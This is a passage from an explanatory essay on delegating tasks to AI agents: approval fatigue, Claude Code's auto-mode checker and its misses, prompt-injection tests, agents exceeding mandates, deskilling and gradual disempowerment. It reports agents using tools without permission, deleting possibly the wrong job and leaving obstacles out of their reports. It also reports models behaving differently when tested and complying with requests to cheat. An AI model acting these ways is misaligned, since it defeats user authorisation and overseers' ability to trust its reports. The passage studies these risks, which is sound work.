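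Experiments on visual search suggest one reason for this. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in images that resembled baggage scans. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Someone checking an agent that is nearly always right also has few errors to find. Skimming is also partly rational, because the effort of reading 1,000 prompts carefully to find one error can outweigh the harm the error would do.

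Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take an action but reject 39% of its plans. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't show that people approve them without reading. Plans also involve matters of taste, which gives people more reasons to reject them.

A study that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. Its 1,053 paid testers knew only that they were in a coding study, and the researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the cartridge example, these values of *d* would make a question worth $0.34 early on and $0.10 later, both less than the cost of the interruption.

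These rates are probably lower than they would be for work that people care about. The testers used an artificial project and had nothing of their own to lose, and it takes more skill to recognise a dangerous command than a wrong shoe size. Those who saw 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic also published the results to justify changing its product, but these flaws alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap between 13.6% and careful review.

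### Programs that approve for the user

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, a second model does most of the approving in place of the user. It examines risky actions and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to go back to asking the user for approval.

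Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. In an early test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, the checker missed about nine (17%). In most of these, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user, for instance because she had approved something similar before. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt.

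Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review. Anthropic paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare the two products by hiding malicious commands in material that the agents read. With Auto-review, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the attacker's command in 5.8% of attempts, compared with 19% when it had full access to the computer. Three recent Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 attempts, and none succeeded. OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly afterwards, so the comparison may be out of date.

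An automated checker takes almost none of the user's attention, so it can examine far more actions than she would. But it is much better suited to detecting danger than to judging her preferences. It could stop an agent from sending her bank details to a stranger, but it can't detect that she would mind a hotel without a lift unless she has said so.

### How users change with experience

Many programmers had loosened the controls before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had also written rules that approved some commands in advance. Almost all of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run practically anything.

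In a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop approving actions in advance and watch for trouble instead. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that they step in when something looks unusual. The increase is also partly mechanical, since someone who approves each action individually can refuse the next one and has less need to interrupt.

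Growing trust is only one explanation for the rise in automatic approval. The default at the time was to ask about everything, so some users may have been adjusting the product to a preference they had all along, according to a passage from the study reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who disliked giving the agent more freedom may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

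Most users still give the agent short tasks. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of work without human input (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, but the median stayed at about 45 seconds. All these figures come from programming, where users can test the result and restore an earlier version. People may well be slower to reduce their oversight of an agent that spends their money.

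### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

When the agent bargains better than its user, checking can make the result worse. *Choose Your Agent*, the February 2026 experiment by Zhu and colleagues, examined such a case by comparing an adviser, a coach and a delegate. Participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, much as in the game that people, language models and Bayesian agents played earlier. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help. On every turn, players privately chose whether to use the AI or play unaided, but they couldn't veto a move the delegate made for them.

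All three ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions that made it a good trader. In simulations, groups of these agents achieved 59.5% of the greatest possible gain, compared with 53.7% for groups of people without AI. But the researchers didn't tell participants how good the AI was. After the games, more than twice as many participants preferred the adviser as preferred the delegate. Another 15% preferred the coach, and 21% wanted no AI. Those who chose the adviser often said they liked keeping control.

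Groups achieved about 62% of the possible gain when they had access to the delegate, compared with about 56% with the coach and about 54% with the adviser. The delegate's advantage over no AI was statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.033) but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10), so the evidence for it is only suggestive.

The delegate may also have helped people who didn't use it. In those games, players who made all their own offers gained slightly more than players who delegated some of theirs, and about 22% more than players in groups without AI. However, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that good bargainers may have been more likely to play unaided.

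They explain the delegate's success by what they call a human filter. The AI tended to propose larger trades that created more total gain, while people preferred smaller, more even ones. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often making it smaller. The coach had even less influence. Only 30.5% of its users changed their offer after its criticism, and they stuck with their original decision to accept or reject a trade 96% of the time.

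The trades fit this explanation only partly. Accepted offers made with the adviser's help created $3.20 of total gain on average, close to the $3.29 for the delegate's offers, and were about as numerous. The difference was larger for offers people made unaided, which created $3.11 in the delegate games and $2.68 in the adviser games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's offers improved the rest of the market, but the adviser's offers were nearly as good and as numerous, so they should have done the same.

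Time pressure may have contributed, because players had 60 seconds to make an offer and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond, leaving less time to consider its advice. The comparison groups without AI also came from an earlier study. The players were strangers who met for a few short games, whereas modest, even offers could benefit people who need each other's trust for years.

Zhu and colleagues propose a veto window, in which the agent's move goes ahead unless the user stops it in time. This is close to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The user doesn't have to do anything when she is happy with the move, but *d* falls to zero if she isn't looking at her phone.

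### Agents that exceed their mandate

Users would have less need to check if agents reliably kept to their mandates. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents didn't. It calls many of these actions "overeager" because the agent pursued the user's goal by means the user hadn't authorised. One user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer system. The agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it could have been a colleague's. A shopping agent might cancel the wrong subscription in the same way.

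Overeagerness is hard to remove because it resembles the persistence that makes an agent useful. OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to work more independently and not to give up easily when it met an obstacle, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). In tests, the model also tried to use a tool or service without proper permission, and it was more likely to mislead users about what it had done. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to users, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*.

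A user whose agent disregards instructions is safer with limits that someone else enforces, such as a payment card that declines anything over $80, because clearer instructions won't protect her. Misleading reports are a separate problem because they make the agent's work harder to check afterwards. If an agent books a hotel but doesn't mention that it couldn't confirm a late check-in, the user has no reason to look further and may arrive at midnight to find the door locked.

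The successor model only partly improved on this. OpenAI published its safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, on 17 November 2026. According to the passages thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version before the shelved one, on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work.

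Such tests don't show how often an agent will overstep in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which some models often reasoned about what a test was looking for. Those models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores are more useful for choosing between two models than for estimating *q* on a particular errand.

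Most of this evidence comes from the companies that sell the agents. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations, including the testing groups METR and Apollo Research, access to its internal models and monitoring systems. The four are to publish reports. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California had just sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", a claim no court has yet tested.

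## What delegation does to human agency

An AI agent can follow its mandate exactly and still leave its user with less control over her own life. Human agency is the capacity to form one's own aims, act on them with understanding, and change course. Delegation can weaken one of these abilities without affecting the others, as the following examples of three imaginary users show.

A nurse has an AI agent file her tax return. She still aims to pay what she owes and no more. She understands the return less well than if she had filled it in herself, which matters if the agent claims a deduction she isn't entitled to, because she has to answer to the tax office for it. But she can easily do next year's return herself or hire an accountant.

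A father with little free time lets an agent choose which friends he meets. He can overrule any suggestion, but delegating the choice could still affect his aims, because noticing whom he misses is part of being a friend. If the agent favours people who live nearby and reply quickly, he may stop thinking about an old friend who does neither. He can't fully undo the effects either, since a friendship he has neglected for three years may be gone when he wants it back.

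A student is looking for a flat in a city where landlords' software responds only to other software. She knows what she wants, reads every lease and has an excellent agent, but she can't search without one. A more capable agent would solve most of the nurse's problem, but it wouldn't solve the student's, because she would still have no choice about using it.

### How delegation can extend agency

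People often get more control over their lives by acting through someone else. A tenant who hires a lawyer to fight an eviction decides that she wants to stay in her home, and the lawyer works out how. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the client sets the objectives and decides whether to settle, while the lawyer has more freedom over the means. The tenant couldn't have drafted the motions herself, so hiring the lawyer makes her more likely to keep her home.

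AI agents could offer similar help with matters too small to justify a lawyer. The US tax agency has estimated that an average individual return takes about 13 hours. If the nurse's agent cuts this to one hour of answering questions and checking, she gains 12 hours for things she cares about. An agent may also let someone who speaks little English, or who is too anxious to phone a landlord, negotiate a lease for the first time.

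In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic employees, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. Someone who has GPS, for example, can lose the ability to navigate by the stars without being disempowered. They take a similar view of deference. A doctor could easily disempower a patient, because the doctor controls her access to drugs and much of what she knows about her own health. Whether this happens depends on whether the doctor does what the patient considers best for herself.

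### Whether aims stay fixed

The case for extension assumes that people settle their ends first and then hand over the means. The philosopher John Dewey disputed this in 1939, using a comic story by the essayist Charles Lamb. In the story, villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and they go on burning down houses to get more. Dewey argued that nobody can sensibly decide how much she wants roast pork without knowing what it takes to get it. Working out the means is therefore part of deciding what to want.

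The nurse might do some of this while filling in her tax return. She could notice that $6,000 of overtime left her with about $4,000 after tax, and decide to work fewer shifts. If an agent filed the return for her, even perfectly, filing wouldn't lead her to that thought. The agent could put the figure in a summary, but only if its developer or the nurse had seen a reason to ask for it.

For the father, the means are part of the end, because his friends value an invitation partly because he thought of them. An agent that does the thinking for him can't give them quite the same thing, however well it chooses.

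The assumption is safest when a user would accept a result no matter how it was reached, as with toner that fits the printer. It is weaker when people find out what they want by comparing options, as the buyers of second-hand music dictionaries did in Hsee's experiment. Most errands are probably more like buying toner. But an agent that starts with errands can easily take on more personal choices, because the user gives instructions for both in the same way.

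### Whether unused skills fade

Critics of delegation argue that its effects build on each other. People get worse at what they no longer do, so they rely on the agent more. The agent then influences what they want as well as how they get it. Once most people have agents, those who would rather go without one find the disadvantages too great.

The best-known evidence on skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The software ran only on some days, so *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) could compare how doctors performed without it in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

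Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After the clinics introduced it, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without it. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

The patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but included more men, which would raise it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that a seasonal change or some other difference between the periods could still explain the drop. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have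 missed less dangerous growths.

Even if AI caused the drop, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive because they were used to the software pointing things out. A trial in Norway fits this explanation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

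Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after giving it up, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. Once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination, their rates before and after AI were almost the same. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may be temporary, because the doctors there were still using AI on other days. But their trial could have missed a modest loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and experience gained over the two years could have hidden a decline.

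Other studies are more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe research by Okumura and others in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline over three years. A journal editorial welcomed this result under the title *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study of six doctors, found that training with AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies.

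A loss of unaided skill can also be worth accepting. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. A clinic that started at 28.4% would reach 36.5% with AI, and on the Polish figures its rate without AI would fall to 22.4%. It would still find adenomas in more patients overall than before if it used AI in at least 43% of examinations. Some studies of everyday practice have found smaller benefits from AI, which would raise the share of examinations needed.

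None of this research concerns shopping or bargaining, and the findings probably don't carry over exactly. The doctors kept doing the examination while software pointed things out, so they stayed in practice. The nurse's agent does the whole tax return. If she never learns what a deduction is, she can't catch a false one, even if she reads everything the agent asks her to approve.

### Whether agents shape what people want

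Suppose the father's agent suggests three friends a week and treats his acceptances as evidence of whom he likes. The friends it suggests early get more chances to be accepted, so it suggests them again. After a year, its record shows a clear preference for them, and by then the record may be right, because he has shared more with these friends and lost touch with the rest. Testing how well the agent predicts his choices would not reveal a problem.

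Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from about a week in December 2025, for people handing over judgements like these. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models rate the conversations for three risks: that a user would come to believe something false, adopt the AI's moral judgements in place of her own, or let it make decisions that should express her values.

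Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed delusions or invented information, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a partner or relative and apparently sent Claude's messages word for word. A few later expressed regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in this way in about one in 5,600 conversations. The true rate is probably higher, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the AI.

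Users rated the risky conversations more favourably than average, but they rated those in which they had acted on what Claude said, against their own values, well below average. People may therefore like this kind of help until something goes wrong. A developer that trained its model on such ratings could encourage disempowering answers. But when Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, it did little to encourage or discourage disempowering ones.

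The users mostly asked for these verdicts and scripts, so the study is better evidence that some people willingly give up judgements than that AI takes them away. It also covers only one company's chat service, where people mainly seek advice. Because it examines each conversation separately, it can't show whether anyone's aims changed over months, which is what the father should worry about. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated, the risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

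### When going without an agent becomes too costly

Looking for a flat without an AI agent can become pointless even if it is still allowed. Suppose 40 people enquire about a flat and the landlord reads only the first ten messages. If they all write their own messages and are equally fast, each has a 25% chance of being read. If five of them use agents that reply within seconds, the landlord will read those five messages, and the other 35 people will compete for the remaining five places, so their chance drops to 14%. Once ten people use agents, everyone else's chance is zero.

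If all 40 get agents, each is back to a 25% chance. They save the time it takes to write a message, but anyone who gives up her agent now has no chance at all, so the agents that each person freely chose to get are no longer optional.

There is little direct evidence for this step, because few markets have enough agents yet. Similar cases exist with older technology, such as British car parks that take payment only through an app. People can also fall behind for reasons other than speed. Baronchelli warns that if agents read applications and prefer machine-written text, as models did in Laurito and colleagues' experiments, people may need a machine to speak for them just to be heard.

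In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use lawyers as an example of help that people can't refuse, and expect that some parts of culture may become just as inaccessible without AI. But American federal courts, for example, let people represent themselves, though many who do so fare badly. A city could similarly require landlords to accept a plain form and to choose at random among everyone who applies within two days. The student would then have the same chance with or without an agent.

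### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegation can also let people avoid knowing exactly what they have asked for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a standard measure of cheating. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported each result, earning as many cents as the number they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

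In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the job to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the program what to report for each number | about 75% |
| They chose one of three sets of examples for the program to learn from | about 50% |
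| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, had very similar results. Köbis and colleagues explain that turning a dial towards profit lets people leave the lying to the machine without having to state the lie themselves, as they would in writing a rule such as "if the die shows 2, report 6".

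The 15% figure is hard to interpret because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. People who set it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time, and some may have chosen a middle setting because it seemed a sensible compromise. But the main findings held when the researchers measured how far the reports exceeded the true rolls, and when they changed the labels on the dial. It is therefore safer to conclude that vague goals increase cheating than that 85% of people will cheat.

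Köbis and colleagues next tested instructions written in ordinary sentences, which is how most people instruct today's agents. They had 390 people write instructions for both a human agent and a machine. The writers said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than humans. Another 975 people acted as the human agents, and many refused to cheat even though they would have earned more by complying. But GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

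A second task was closer to real life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. This time, people asked machines to cheat slightly more than they asked humans to, intending machines to declare 82.9% of the income on average and humans 85.0%. Across both tasks, human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, while machines obeyed about 60% to 95%.

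Reminding the models that dishonesty is wrong had little effect on most of them. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the user's instruction worked best, but someone would have to write such a ban for every task. The models tested are now old, and current models may refuse more often. But GPT-4 responded better to the warnings than the newer models in the study did, so that improvement can't be assumed. The stakes were also only a few cents, and someone who risks a fine for tax fraud has more reason to be careful.

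Delegation can make people more cooperative. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports an experiment in which players had to contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. Players who delegated to artificial agents cooperated more, perhaps because someone who chooses a generous agent in advance can't change her mind when another player gives less. The same paper describes earlier work in which people who had to choose a human agent to share money for them tended to pick one who gave little away. Using a delegate to avoid blame therefore predates AI, but human delegates can refuse instructions, which early language models rarely did.

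### Institutions that no longer need people

A soldier who won't fire on a crowd is a more serious case of a human agent refusing an order. Kulveit and colleagues think societies depend on such people more than they realise. In their view, institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Governments and companies also need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing.

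In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies supply coffee because people have money to spend on it, and most people have money because they work. If AI did nearly all the work more cheaply, people could no longer earn that money through wages. Strikes would lose their force, and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies instead of pay. Firms and states that kept people in charge would tend to lose to those that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

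They compare the result to "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income and so need their citizens less. Many such states are undemocratic, but political scientists disagree about whether oil is the cause. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reported in 2011, using data going back as far as 1800, that reliance on oil and minerals hadn't generally made countries less democratic. Michael Ross and others think it has done so since the 1970s. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so it may matter whether democracy or oil comes first.

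Delegated shopping is only a small part of this. A woman whose agent buys her coffee still earns the money, and the agent still has to buy coffee she likes. The argument is much stronger if AI also takes her job, which shopping agents alone won't do. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote both *Gradual Disempowerment* and the later study of Claude conversations. In the later study, they and their colleagues suggest that people working with AI will first outcompete people working alone. If the AI's values influence that joint work, institutions could drift away from what people want long before AI replaces human workers.

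### Terms that nobody authorised

People can also lose influence while they keep their jobs and their money. Baronchelli begins with Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that a representative who makes an authorised agreement "bindeth thereby the author", meaning the person he acts for. Hobbes's rule fits an AI agent well, since its user answers for the bargains she authorised, but it doesn't cover the conventions that emerge when thousands of agents bargain with each other.

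Suppose tenants in a city usually pay one month's rent as a deposit. Each tenant tells her AI agent to get the flat and to offer up to two months' rent if necessary. The landlords' agents learn that asking for two months rarely loses them a tenant, so they start asking for it every time. Within a year, two months is normal, and anyone renting a flat for $1,500 a month has another $1,500 tied up. Every tenant authorised her own deposit, but none agreed to the new norm, and they have nobody to complain to about it.

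Human customs also develop without a vote. No one had the authority to raise the usual tip in American restaurants, yet it rose from about 10% to nearly 20% over several decades. Diners could see this happening, argue about it and choose to leave less. The tenants, by contrast, see only their own leases, and their agents may change the norm in months. Baronchelli's test for such cases is whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together can reach someone with the power to put it right. He expects that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly and that nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms.

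### Voting, law and ownership

People can control the terms of a market without doing the bargaining. Parliament capped most tenancy deposits in England at five weeks' rent in 2019, and the cap protects a tenant whether she haggles, sends an agent or just signs the lease. Retired people no longer contribute much work, but they vote, so governments in rich democracies rarely dare to cut their pensions. Shareholders profit from companies they have never managed. If people keep their votes, legal rights and property, they could let software do nearly all their bargaining and still decide how society treats them.

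Agents might make collective action easier. A boycott usually fades as people forget or find it inconvenient. An agent told "never offer more than one month's deposit" doesn't forget, and if enough tenants gave their agents this instruction, landlords would have to back down.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these powers can survive on their own. Courts and police enforce property rights, and AI may eventually do much of their work too. Redistribution could replace lost wages, but people would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Ownership also protects mainly owners, and the richest tenth of American households hold roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households own. Pensioners are weaker evidence than they seem, because they live in countries that still need their children to work.

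Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe how each loss of influence leads to the next but leave out the reactions that could stop it. People form movements, change their minds and fight over new technology, so a trend can slow down or reverse. Their beliefs about AI matter as well as what it does, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. But Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause severe social conflict before the technology arrives.

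This criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", because companies that gain from AI would use their money to influence politics and culture. But they don't show that such companies would usually win. Jedlička's historical examples show that people can redirect a technology, but they don't show that people will do so in time.

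To resist, people also need to know what is happening. Parliament could cap deposits because tenants knew what they were paying and complained about it. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision and how many major company decisions they make. A tenants' group could collect a few hundred leases each year and publish the average deposit, which would be enough to reveal a rise from one month's rent to two.
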